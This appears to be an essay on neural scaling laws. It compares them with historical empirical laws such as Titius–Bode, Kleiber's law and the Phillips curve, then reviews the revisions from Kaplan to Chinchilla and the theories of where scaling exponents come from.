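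The density difference between a liquid and its vapor shrinks as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, T_c. Jules Verschaffelt had measured an exponent of about 0.34 by 1900, but few theorists took notice. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim compiled data on eight substances, including argon, oxygen and methane, and found that they fell close to one curve, with a density difference of 3.5 t^(1/3) times the critical density, where t = 1 − T/T_c. At one percent below T_c, this gives 75 percent of the critical density, while van der Waals's equation gives 40 percent. At a hundredth of a percent below, the figures are 16 and 4 percent. The relative error of mean-field theory therefore grows near the critical point, which the theory was meant to describe.

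The explanation came from renormalization, which Kenneth Wilson developed in 1971 from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. Physicists divide the material into blocks, replace the molecules in each block with an average, and calculate how the blocks affect one another. They then repeat this with larger blocks. Most details of the molecules fade with each step, as Simon and colleagues note when they compare universality in physics with behavior that different neural networks share. Near the critical point, fluctuations extend so far that the material looks statistically similar at many scales, and only a few quantities keep growing as the blocks get larger.

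The exponent follows from how fast they grow. Suppose that enlarging the blocks by a factor s multiplies t by s^y and the density difference, Δ, by s^x. Then

Δ(t) = s^(−x) Δ(s^y t)

This holds for any s, including the value that makes s^y t equal to 1. Substituting that value gives Δ(t) = t^(x/y) Δ(1), a power law with exponent x/y. Modern calculations for three-dimensional systems of this type give x = 0.518 and y = 1.587, so the exponent is 0.326, which agrees with precise measurements. Guggenheim's 1/3 was a good approximation to this exponent, which isn't a simple fraction.

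The values of x and y depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the system and the range of its forces, but not on which molecules it contains. This explains the universality that Batterman discussed. Physicists put systems with the same exponents in one universality class, and ordinary fluids share theirs with magnets whose spins can point only up or down. The critical temperatures and the coefficients still differ from one material to the next. Mean-field theory's exponent of 1/2 is still correct in more than four dimensions, and even in three the theory can be a good approximation far enough from T_c, or when forces have a very long range.

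### Planetary distances and metabolic rates

A successful forecast can make a law look safer than it is. The Titius–Bode rule, which Johann Titius published in 1766 and Johann Bode made popular, puts the planets at distances of

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where the unit is the earth's distance from the sun and n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The rule gave two good forecasts, for Uranus and for the dwarf planet Ceres, which filled an empty place between Mars and Jupiter. The table compares these forecasts and the one for Neptune with Kepler's third law, using the distances and periods in Princeton University's *Sol Planetary System Data*.

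| Body and year of discovery | Distance from Titius–Bode | Actual distance | Period from Kepler's law (years) | Actual period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1781 | 19.6 | 19.19 | 84.06 | 84.02 |
| Ceres, 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Neptune, 1846 | 38.8 | 30.07 | 164.9 | 164.8 |

The Titius–Bode rule misses Neptune's distance by 29 percent, while Kepler's law is within 0.1 percent for all three bodies. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams both started from the Titius–Bode distance when they calculated where to look for Neptune. Their calculations still worked because they relied mainly on Newton's theory and the observed motion of Uranus.

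Titius could choose three constants, make an exception for Mercury and skip an empty place, all to match six known planets, so a close fit is not surprising. Two later successes are better evidence, but both came from the same solar system, and nobody had derived how far out the pattern should continue.

Kleiber's law of metabolism has much more data behind it. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber plotted the resting energy use of birds and mammals against body mass on logarithmic axes. He found a nearly straight line with a slope of about 0.74, and biologists later rounded this exponent to 3/4. An older argument gave an exponent of 2/3, because animals lose heat through their skin and surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume. For two animals a millionfold apart in mass, the ratio of energy use is 3.2 times larger with an exponent of 3/4 than with 2/3.

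In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent relating metabolic rate to body mass from the geometry of branching networks such as blood vessels. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed 619 species of mammals, corrected for differences in body temperature, and got an exponent close to 2/3. Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues offered an explanation for the disagreement in 2010. They found that the data for mammals curve upward on a log-log plot, with a slope of roughly 0.6 for a 10-gram animal, 0.7 at one kilogram and 0.9 at a tonne. The exponent from a straight-line fit therefore depends on the mix of small and large animals in the sample.

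Larger animals clearly tend to use less energy per kilogram of body mass, with elephants using far less than mice. But if the log-log plot of metabolic rate against body mass is really curved, no single exponent describes it, and a derivation of exactly 3/4 explains only an average over one choice of animals. Anyone who fits a single exponent to neural network losses runs a similar risk.

### The Phillips curve

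In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared wage growth in Britain with unemployment. The equation he fitted has the same form as a scaling law with a floor:

wage growth = −0.9 + 9.638 × U^(−1.394)

Here U is the unemployment rate, and both quantities are in percent. Phillips fitted the curve to data from 1861 to 1913 and found that it also described much of the period from 1948 to 1957. The curve gives wage growth of 2.8 percent at 2 percent unemployment and about zero at 5.5 percent. In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented an American version as a menu of choices for a government, which could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

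Phillips's relation between unemployment and wage growth broke down in the 1970s. His equation gives wage growth of 0.5 percent at 4 percent unemployment, roughly the British rate in 1975, but British pay rose by more than 20 percent that year. In the United States, unemployment and inflation were both far higher in 1975 than in the mid-1960s.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s. They argued that inflation lowers unemployment only while it is higher than people expect, because workers who foresee higher prices ask for higher wages. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent minus half of any unexpected inflation. As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, unemployment is 4 percent in a year with 4 percent inflation and 6 percent in a year with none. An economist who fits a line to such years will conclude that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down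 to 3 percent. But if the government then holds inflation at 6 percent, people come to expect it, and unemployment goes back to 5 percent.

Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. The numbers in a fitted economic relation reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on current policy. Changing the policy therefore changes the numbers, so a relation that fits well under one policy can still mislead economists about the effects of another. Lucas thought they should instead model what people want and know, which is less likely to change with policy.

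Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that statistical relations fitted to the American economy had stayed fairly stable when the Federal Reserve changed its policy, because the changes had been too small to move them much. Central banks still use versions of the Phillips curve that include expected inflation. These versions describe only a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which is much less than the menu of choices between the two presented in 1960.

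### What separated the survivors

A law's survival depended on whether its tests varied the quantity that limits it, which can be hard to identify before a theory exists. Testing across a wide range of scales did not guarantee that a law would last. The Titius–Bode rule fitted distances that differed fiftyfold, and Kleiber's law covers a far wider range of body masses, while Dulong and Petit worked near a single temperature.

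Holding across independent systems was a better sign that a law would last. Kepler's exponent held for the moons of Jupiter as well as for the planets, and the exponent measured in fluids also appeared in magnets, whereas the Titius–Bode rule rested on one solar system. Mammals are an intermediate case because the measurements cover hundreds of species, but those species share ancestors and much of their anatomy. Language models are in a similar position as long as most of them use transformers and train on much of the same web text.

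It also helped that physicists could deliberately look for the limits of a law by heating a diamond or bringing a fluid within a thousandth of a degree of its critical point. Biologists can't enlarge a mouse to the size of a horse while holding everything else fixed. Deep learning researchers can intervene as the physicists did, by changing the width of a network or the amount of its data and leaving the rest alone, although the largest runs are too expensive for this.

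The Phillips curve was also vulnerable because the people it described could change their behavior in response to policies based on it. Planets and fluids don't respond to predictions about them, and neither does a training run, whose loss doesn't depend on forecasts once the recipe and data are fixed. But developers do respond to scaling laws. After Hoffmann and colleagues published their results, many developers trained smaller models on more text, which changed the models that existed but not the loss that a given recipe would produce. Lucas's argument therefore applies more strongly to a relation fitted across the models that companies choose to release than to one fitted to controlled runs.

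### The laws that textbooks leave out

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers found many physical laws by measurement and explained them only later. They name the laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Faraday, Ohm, Poiseuille and Planck, and conclude that deep learning will probably keep producing empirical laws as it matures. But their list includes only laws that lasted, and textbooks have little reason to teach the others. For example, few people now learn Grosch's law, a 1950s rule that a computer's power grows as the square of its price. It stopped being useful once cheap microprocessors arrived. Simon and colleagues do warn that most large-scale statistics of networks obey no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

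The objection is right that neither a list of famous laws nor the six cases here can show what share of fitted relations survive. That would require a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. The nearest thing may be the Open Science Collaboration's attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies, published in 2015. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repetitions did. Most of these studies tested single effects in small samples, so the figure does not carry over to laws with hundreds of measurements behind them, but it is far lower than a reader of textbooks would expect.

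Selection is less of a problem when comparing laws that lasted with laws that failed, because the failures are part of the evidence. Hindsight is a bigger worry there, since one can always find some difference between two groups once the results are known. The best check is whether people could have seen the weakness beforehand. Friedman and Phelps saw it in the Phillips curve, and anyone in 1800 could have noticed that the Titius–Bode rule was based on only one solar system. The weakness in Dulong and Petit's law became clear only when chemists measured diamond. The historical record is therefore a reasonable guide to which tests to run on a scaling law, such as trying it on systems that share neither architecture nor data, but not to the odds that the law will pass them.

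## Which parts of the scaling laws have already been revised?

Scaling laws for neural networks are less than ten years old, but researchers have already changed the formula, several of its exponents and the advice they draw from it. These changes came from larger experiments, better tuning and corrected arithmetic rather than from a new theory, so they give some idea of how much a law can change without one.

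### The first curves

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported the first broad test, done at the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took random subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best network at each size. The work used about 50 years of processor time. Most of the networks were recurrent designs that transformers have since replaced, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

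In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents ran from about 0.07 for language to 0.35 for images, while the theory of the time mostly gave 0.5 or 1. Models that predict whole words had an exponent of 0.066, so doubling the text lowers their loss by only 4.5 percent.

Better networks and optimizers shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. Two quite different recurrent designs had nearly the same exponent on word-level language modeling. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam lowered the loss of a character-level model by about 5 percent but left its exponent almost unchanged (0.094 and 0.095). The error measure affected the exponent more. For the same image networks, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when a correct answer anywhere in the first five guesses counted.

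Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the study of scaling laws to transformers. They trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted power laws with no lower limit on the loss. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. They also derived from these runs that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

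Many developers planned accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues then used three methods to estimate the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Under their rule, model size and training data should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold.

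"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" directly compared smaller and larger models trained with the same amount of computation. At 10^21 operations, a model of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.7 billion, close to the size that the older rule recommended. At a budget several hundred times larger, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. These two models were the only comparable runs at that scale.

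### One budget under both rules

Suppose a developer has 10^24 operations to spend. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for the best number of parameters is

N = 1.3 billion × C_min^0.73

C_min is the compute that training with very small batches would need, measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, it is half the actual compute. The budget is 11,574 petaflop-days, so C_min is 5,787 and the number of parameters, N, is 725 billion. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the budget covers 230 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 67 billion parameters for 5.76 × 10^23 operations, which scales up to 88 billion for this budget. The last column of the table applies the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the Chinchilla data.

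| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 725 billion | 230 billion | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 88 billion | 1.9 trillion | 21 | 1.96 |

Reducible loss is 27 percent higher under the older rule, although the difference in total loss is small. By the same formula, a developer following the newer rule could reach a loss of 2.00 with about a quarter of the compute, which is a compute multiplier of nearly four. The true multiplier may be higher, because the five outlying Chinchilla runs suggest that the formula underestimates loss at the older rule's low ratio of tokens to parameters.

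Kaplan and colleagues had expected a problem at about this scale. Their rule increased the data so slowly that the loss predicted by their compute law would eventually fall below the minimum their data law allowed. The two curves crossed at around 10^4 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point, although neither had shown any sign of a limit in their experiments.

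### Why the rules disagreed

Part of the answer is bookkeeping. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the curves for networks of different depths then lined up better. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this does to the exponent. In the Chinchilla family, total parameters are approximately

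N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. At N = 10 million the embeddings make up half the model, and at one billion only about 5 percent. In a very small model, doubling the counted parameters therefore increases the total by much less than double, and the size penalty falls slowly. The counted size has to grow faster to keep that penalty in balance with the one for data, which pushes up the exponent.

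To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the losses of 20 models across the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. They then fitted how the best model size grows with compute, leaving out embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla values and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models, all under five million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. When embeddings are left out, the underlying relation is not a power law, though it looks like one over a limited range.

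In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result experimentally with transformers of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the procedure after another, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, on two collections of web text.

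| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the final layer's operations | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. For every model, they raised the learning rate from near zero over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before this warm-up ended. The long warm-up made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the best size seemed to rise steeply once the models were large enough to train past it.

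Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate schedule. They thought Kaplan and colleagues had hidden the value of more data by using one long schedule for runs of every length. A mismatched schedule does raise the loss, but when Porian and colleagues matched it to each run, the exponent fell by only 0.03, and they eventually reproduced the Chinchilla exponent without decaying the learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that schedules mattered little. The two studies attribute different shares of the gap to counting, partly because Pearce and Song started from an exponent of 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88.

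All of these faults shrink as models grow. A large model's embeddings are a tiny share of its parameters, and a fixed warm-up is a small part of a long run. Kaplan and colleagues measured real trends in small models, but those trends partly reflected effects specific to small models, and they extrapolated their rule to scales where those effects had vanished.

Another apparent conflict is between the compute exponents. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.050 (0.057 before the batch-size correction), whereas the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 0.178. Most of the difference arises because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss, so their exponent describes the total loss, while the Chinchilla exponent describes only the reducible part. For a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the reducible part is 28 percent of the total, so the exponent for the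 total loss is 0.28 × 0.178, or 0.050. At 10^24 operations, the reducible part falls to 7 percent and the exponent for the total loss falls to 0.013. A pure power law fitted to small models would therefore greatly overstate how much more compute would reduce the loss.

### What tuning does to the evidence

Careful tuning makes the laws look better, which makes it harder to judge how durable they are. Hestness and colleagues searched for better settings when their language models drifted above the trend line on larger datasets, and increasing the batch size and learning rate closed much of the gap. Porian and colleagues found that only their fully tuned series followed a curve that extrapolated well, and they suggest treating a predictable trend as a sign of good tuning.

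A researcher who keeps tuning until the points reach the line can't count the line as an independent discovery. But tuning can only find lower losses, so it couldn't hide a best achievable loss that stayed above the line. The law then applies only to well-tuned runs. The fairest test is a forecast made before the large run finishes, using settings chosen in advance.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula aC^b + c, with c as the floor, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted the final loss on its internal code, and the actual loss matched closely. OpenAI extrapolated much further than the Marin team, but it also used a single recipe, which it had designed to behave predictably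 across scales.

A small error in the exponent also has fairly little effect on a forecast of total loss. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 10 percent. If the reducible loss is 7 percent of the total, as in the example above, the predicted total changes by only about 0.7 percent.

### The refit of the Chinchilla data

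Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which fits the whole loss formula at once. The correction raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37 and the data coefficient from 411 to 2,085. The two fits still predict similar losses because the changes partly cancel. At 100 billion tokens, the data penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.20, but the loss floor is 0.12 higher, which makes up the difference.

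Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result too small and caused the fitting program to stop early. They also rounded the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, and using the rounded figure inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also made the results look more precise than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of the exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. Their data coefficient is far less certain, with a standard error of 1,293 on a value of 2,085. A theoretical data exponent of 0.33 is slightly above the original estimate and slightly below the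 refitted one. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent is exactly one third, and they count both estimates as close.

### Where a single power law fails

Some curves bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

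Here y is the error, x is the scale and a is the floor. The exponent is c₀ well below the break at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula can describe error that rises before falling again, and skills such as arithmetic that improve suddenly after a long delay. Caballero and colleagues found that it extrapolated considerably better than earlier forms on the tasks they tried.

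The formula also shows why some breaks are impossible to predict from smaller runs. Suppose c₁ is 0.2 and a run is at a tenth of the break scale. If f is 1, the break already lowers the reducible error by about 2 percent, which careful measurements might detect. If f is 0.1, the break is sharper and the effect is two parts in a trillion, which is too small to detect. Hoffmann and colleagues saw gentler bending in their own data. Small, medium and large runs gave different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than their rule implies.

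Filtering the training data might also make error fall faster than a power law. Hestness and colleagues suggested this in 2017, since a network already trained on many random examples learns little from one more. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues analyzed the idea mathematically for a simple network that learns to imitate another. They found that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if one can rank the examples well and discard a growing share as the pool grows. They then trained image classifiers on pruned datasets, and error again fell faster than a power law.

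The horizontal axis in that result counts only the examples kept, but someone still has to collect and rank the rest. The experiments also used images, not the text that large language models train on. The result does not contradict the older curves, which describe random samples, but it shows that random sampling is one of their conditions. Nobody had needed to state that condition while everyone sampled randomly.

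### How fitting choices move an extrapolation

Work from 2025 and 2026 has shifted its focus from the networks to how the curves are fitted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers omit details needed to repeat the work. The survey offers a checklist but no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

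The Chinchilla result holds up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's main conclusions withstand sizable distortions of the inputs and are most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count is an error of this kind, because it removes a larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

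A fit depends as much on which runs it includes as on how many. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. The data penalty B/D^β then becomes a constant divided by N^β, which is hard to distinguish from the size penalty because α and β are nearly equal. The formula may match every run and still predict poorly at another ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting formulas to runs at one ratio and predicting runs at other ratios. On average, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78 percent of the variation in those runs and Kaplan and colleagues' only 50 percent. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the software changed only the exponents and left the coefficients at their starting values, a fault much like the one in the original Chinchilla fit.

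Developers often don't use the compute-optimal ratio of training text to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run. Developers therefore need the scaling formula to hold across a range of ratios.

The way the two penalties combine is also unsettled. Hoffmann and colleagues add them, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues had put both inside one bracket:

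L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data. In this version extra text helps a large model more than a small one. *Skaling* (2026) combines exponents like Hoffmann and colleagues' with a coupling like the older one. On Farseer, an independent family of training runs, the additive formula explains 99.5 percent of the variation and the coupled one 99.8 percent. They look equally good on that measure, but the additive formula's errors are about three times as large when extrapolating to bigger models and twice as large for more data. At the farthest extrapolation the two are nearly level. When the fit uses only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the additive formula's error there is six times the other's.

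Hoffmann and colleagues' second method can introduce a small bias into the estimate of the best model size. It fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size at fixed compute, and takes the lowest point as the best size. The curve implied by their own formula is symmetric only if α equals β. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point is slightly off, by an amount that depends on the sizes sampled. Czech and colleagues examined such biases in 2026. A small error does little harm within the measured range, but if it changes with compute, it can grow when the planning rule extends the trend beyond that range.

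### What happened to each part

| Part of the law | Earlier version | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Kaplan and colleagues used pure power laws for the total loss. | The power law survives for the reducible loss, with a floor added. How size and data combine is still open, and some curves need breaks. |
| Exponent | Best model size grew as C^0.73. The first Chinchilla fit gave 0.28 for data. | Best model size grows as about C^0.5. The refit gives 0.37 for data, with a standard error of 0.02. |
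| Coefficient | The first Chinchilla fit gave 411 for data. | The refit gives 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. The value also depends on how one divides text into tokens. |
| Domain | Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end of their range, but expected a breakdown near 10^24 operations. | Forecasts now reach much larger runs, as with GPT-4. They depend on consistent counting, good tuning, randomly sampled data and ratios of tokens to parameters that the fit has covered. |

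## Do the exponents come from the data?

None of these revisions explained why loss falls as a power law or why the exponents have their particular values. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a leading hypothesis that the power laws reflect statistical structure in text and images that networks learn to exploit. If that is right, an exponent should stay the same under many changes of architecture but may change with the training data. Theorists disagree about what the structure is.

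### Data as a surface to divide up

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but photographs of faces differ in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. They therefore lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each, and that more parameters allow smaller regions.

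Suppose the surface is two-dimensional and the network fits a flat piece to each of N squares with sides of length s. Covering the surface takes a number of squares proportional to 1/s². A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the reducible loss grows as the square of a small miss, so it is proportional to s⁴. Halving s therefore takes four times as many squares and divides the reducible loss by sixteen. In d dimensions, halving s takes 2^d times as many regions and still divides the loss by sixteen, which gives

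reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 12 the exponent is 1/3, and the sixteenfold reduction takes 4,096 times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate fixed random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained network, since the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d. Their estimate of d was almost exactly 4 divided by the measured exponent.

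Language models fit the theory much less well. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling study corresponds to a d of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90. They point out that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, because real data may be simpler than a generic smooth function. But their theory describes the loss above its floor, and the 0.076 came from a fit without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, from a fit that includes one, corresponds to a d of about 11.5, which is even further from 90. The bound is too loose to have predicted the exponent.

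The geometric theory suggests a way the law could fail. The surface might be shaped like a pancake, with extra directions in which the data vary only slightly. The thickness would barely affect small models, but a model large enough to resolve it would have more dimensions to divide up, so its loss would fall more slowly with size.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also about 4/d when the network has more than enough parameters. The paper also identifies conditions under which the exponent does not depend on the data. If a model's size stays fixed while its training set grows very large, the random choice of examples shifts its parameters by an amount proportional to 1/√D. Loss is flat at its lowest point,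 so the extra loss is proportional to the square of that shift, or 1/D. A similar argument holds for width, which brings the total to four regimes.

| What grows | What limits the network | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data, with a very large model | How finely the examples cover the surface | About 4/d |
| Parameters, with plentiful data | How finely the model can divide the surface | About 4/d |
| Data, with a model of fixed size | Random variation between training sets | 1 |
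| Width, with a fixed training set | Random variation between finite networks | 1 |

In image experiments, changing the dataset or adding noise to the pictures strongly affected the exponents in the top two rows, but merging the classes into broader categories did not. The exponents therefore seem to depend more on the inputs than on the classification task. However, the match with 4/d was less clear on standard image datasets than in artificial tasks.

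### Skills with unequal frequencies

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the kth most common word appears about 1/k times as often as the most common one. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that skills and pieces of knowledge, which it calls quanta, have a similar distribution. It assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or hasn't, and that it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

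Let the kth skill be useful on a share of the text proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and let each skill remove the same amount of loss wherever it is useful. A network with the first n skills still lacks all the later ones, and their combined share is

(n+1)^(−(1+α)) + (n+2)^(−(1+α)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α

so the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size exponent is α. For data, suppose that a network needs to see a skill used some fixed number of times to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn then satisfies D × n^(−(1+α)) = constant, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the data exponent is α/(1+α).

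Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with these properties. It had 500 tasks, and in each one the network had to report whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With α = 0.4, the formulas give exponents of 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data, and the measured losses roughly followed both power laws. Networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly.

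For real text, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, predicted well. They grouped tokens whose loss gradients pointed in similar directions, which they treated as a sign that the model was using the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The exponent they had measured for model size, 0.083, implies a power of −1.08. That measurement left out the floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that including one nearly doubles the exponent. This would move the expected power to about −1.16, which is closer to −1.24, but the group sizes are measured too imprecisely to confirm much.

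The predicted relation between the two exponents is a harder test. It requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. Given the refitted Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348, the data exponent should be 0.26, but the same fit gives 0.37. The geometric theory, which predicts equal exponents, comes closer. Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes rather than all at once. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, but concede that a smooth process might describe the results more simply.

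Networks in the lazy regime, also called kernel or random-feature models, lead to a sum of the same kind. Theorists can rank the independent patterns in such a network's fixed features by how much of the variation between inputs each accounts for. If the kth pattern's share is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), a model with N parameters captures roughly the N largest patterns and misses the rest. Bahri and colleagues showed that the loss then falls with exponent a as either model size or the amount of data grows. The architecture helps determine the features, so it can change the exponent even when the data stay the same. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a version for text, in which the model predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random codes of limited width. The paper derives how the loss falls with width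 from the Zipf exponent of the tokens, and experiments on two text collections closely matched its curves.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposed an explanation for why data from so many sources might have power-law structure. He modelled a dataset as a grid of possible inputs and randomly linked neighbouring ones, where a link means that the same function can handle both. With few links, the inputs form separate clusters, which represent skills. Above a critical density, one giant cluster dominates and the geometric theory applies. At the critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law that gives a data exponent of 0.5. Both Chinchilla fits give lower values. Brill suggests that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, but an error in the theory would explain the gap equally well.

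### Predicting the exponent from text

The dimension of text and the frequencies of skills are both hard to measure. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on two quantities that are easier to measure. The theory describes how loss falls with the number of training tokens, P, when the model is large enough that its size doesn't matter.

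One quantity describes how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which is the lowest average loss that anyone could reach from those n tokens alone. As n grows, H_n falls toward a limit H_∞, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other describes how closely tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens, one takes the frequency with which they occur n places apart and subtracts the frequency expected by chance. The results form a large matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. They assume that this strength also falls as a power law, n^(−β). (This β is not the data exponent in the standard loss formula.)

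A sample of P tokens gives each of these frequencies with a random error proportional to 1/√P. A model can learn to use tokens n places back only if the correlation is stronger than that error. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√P gives the longest usable context, n*:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of the context within this range, what limits it is the entropy that remains at n*. Substituting n* into the formula for H_n gives

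loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each. The last row of the table gives 95 percent intervals from the eight smallest training sets in each series of GPT-2-style models.

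| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data exponent in training runs | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

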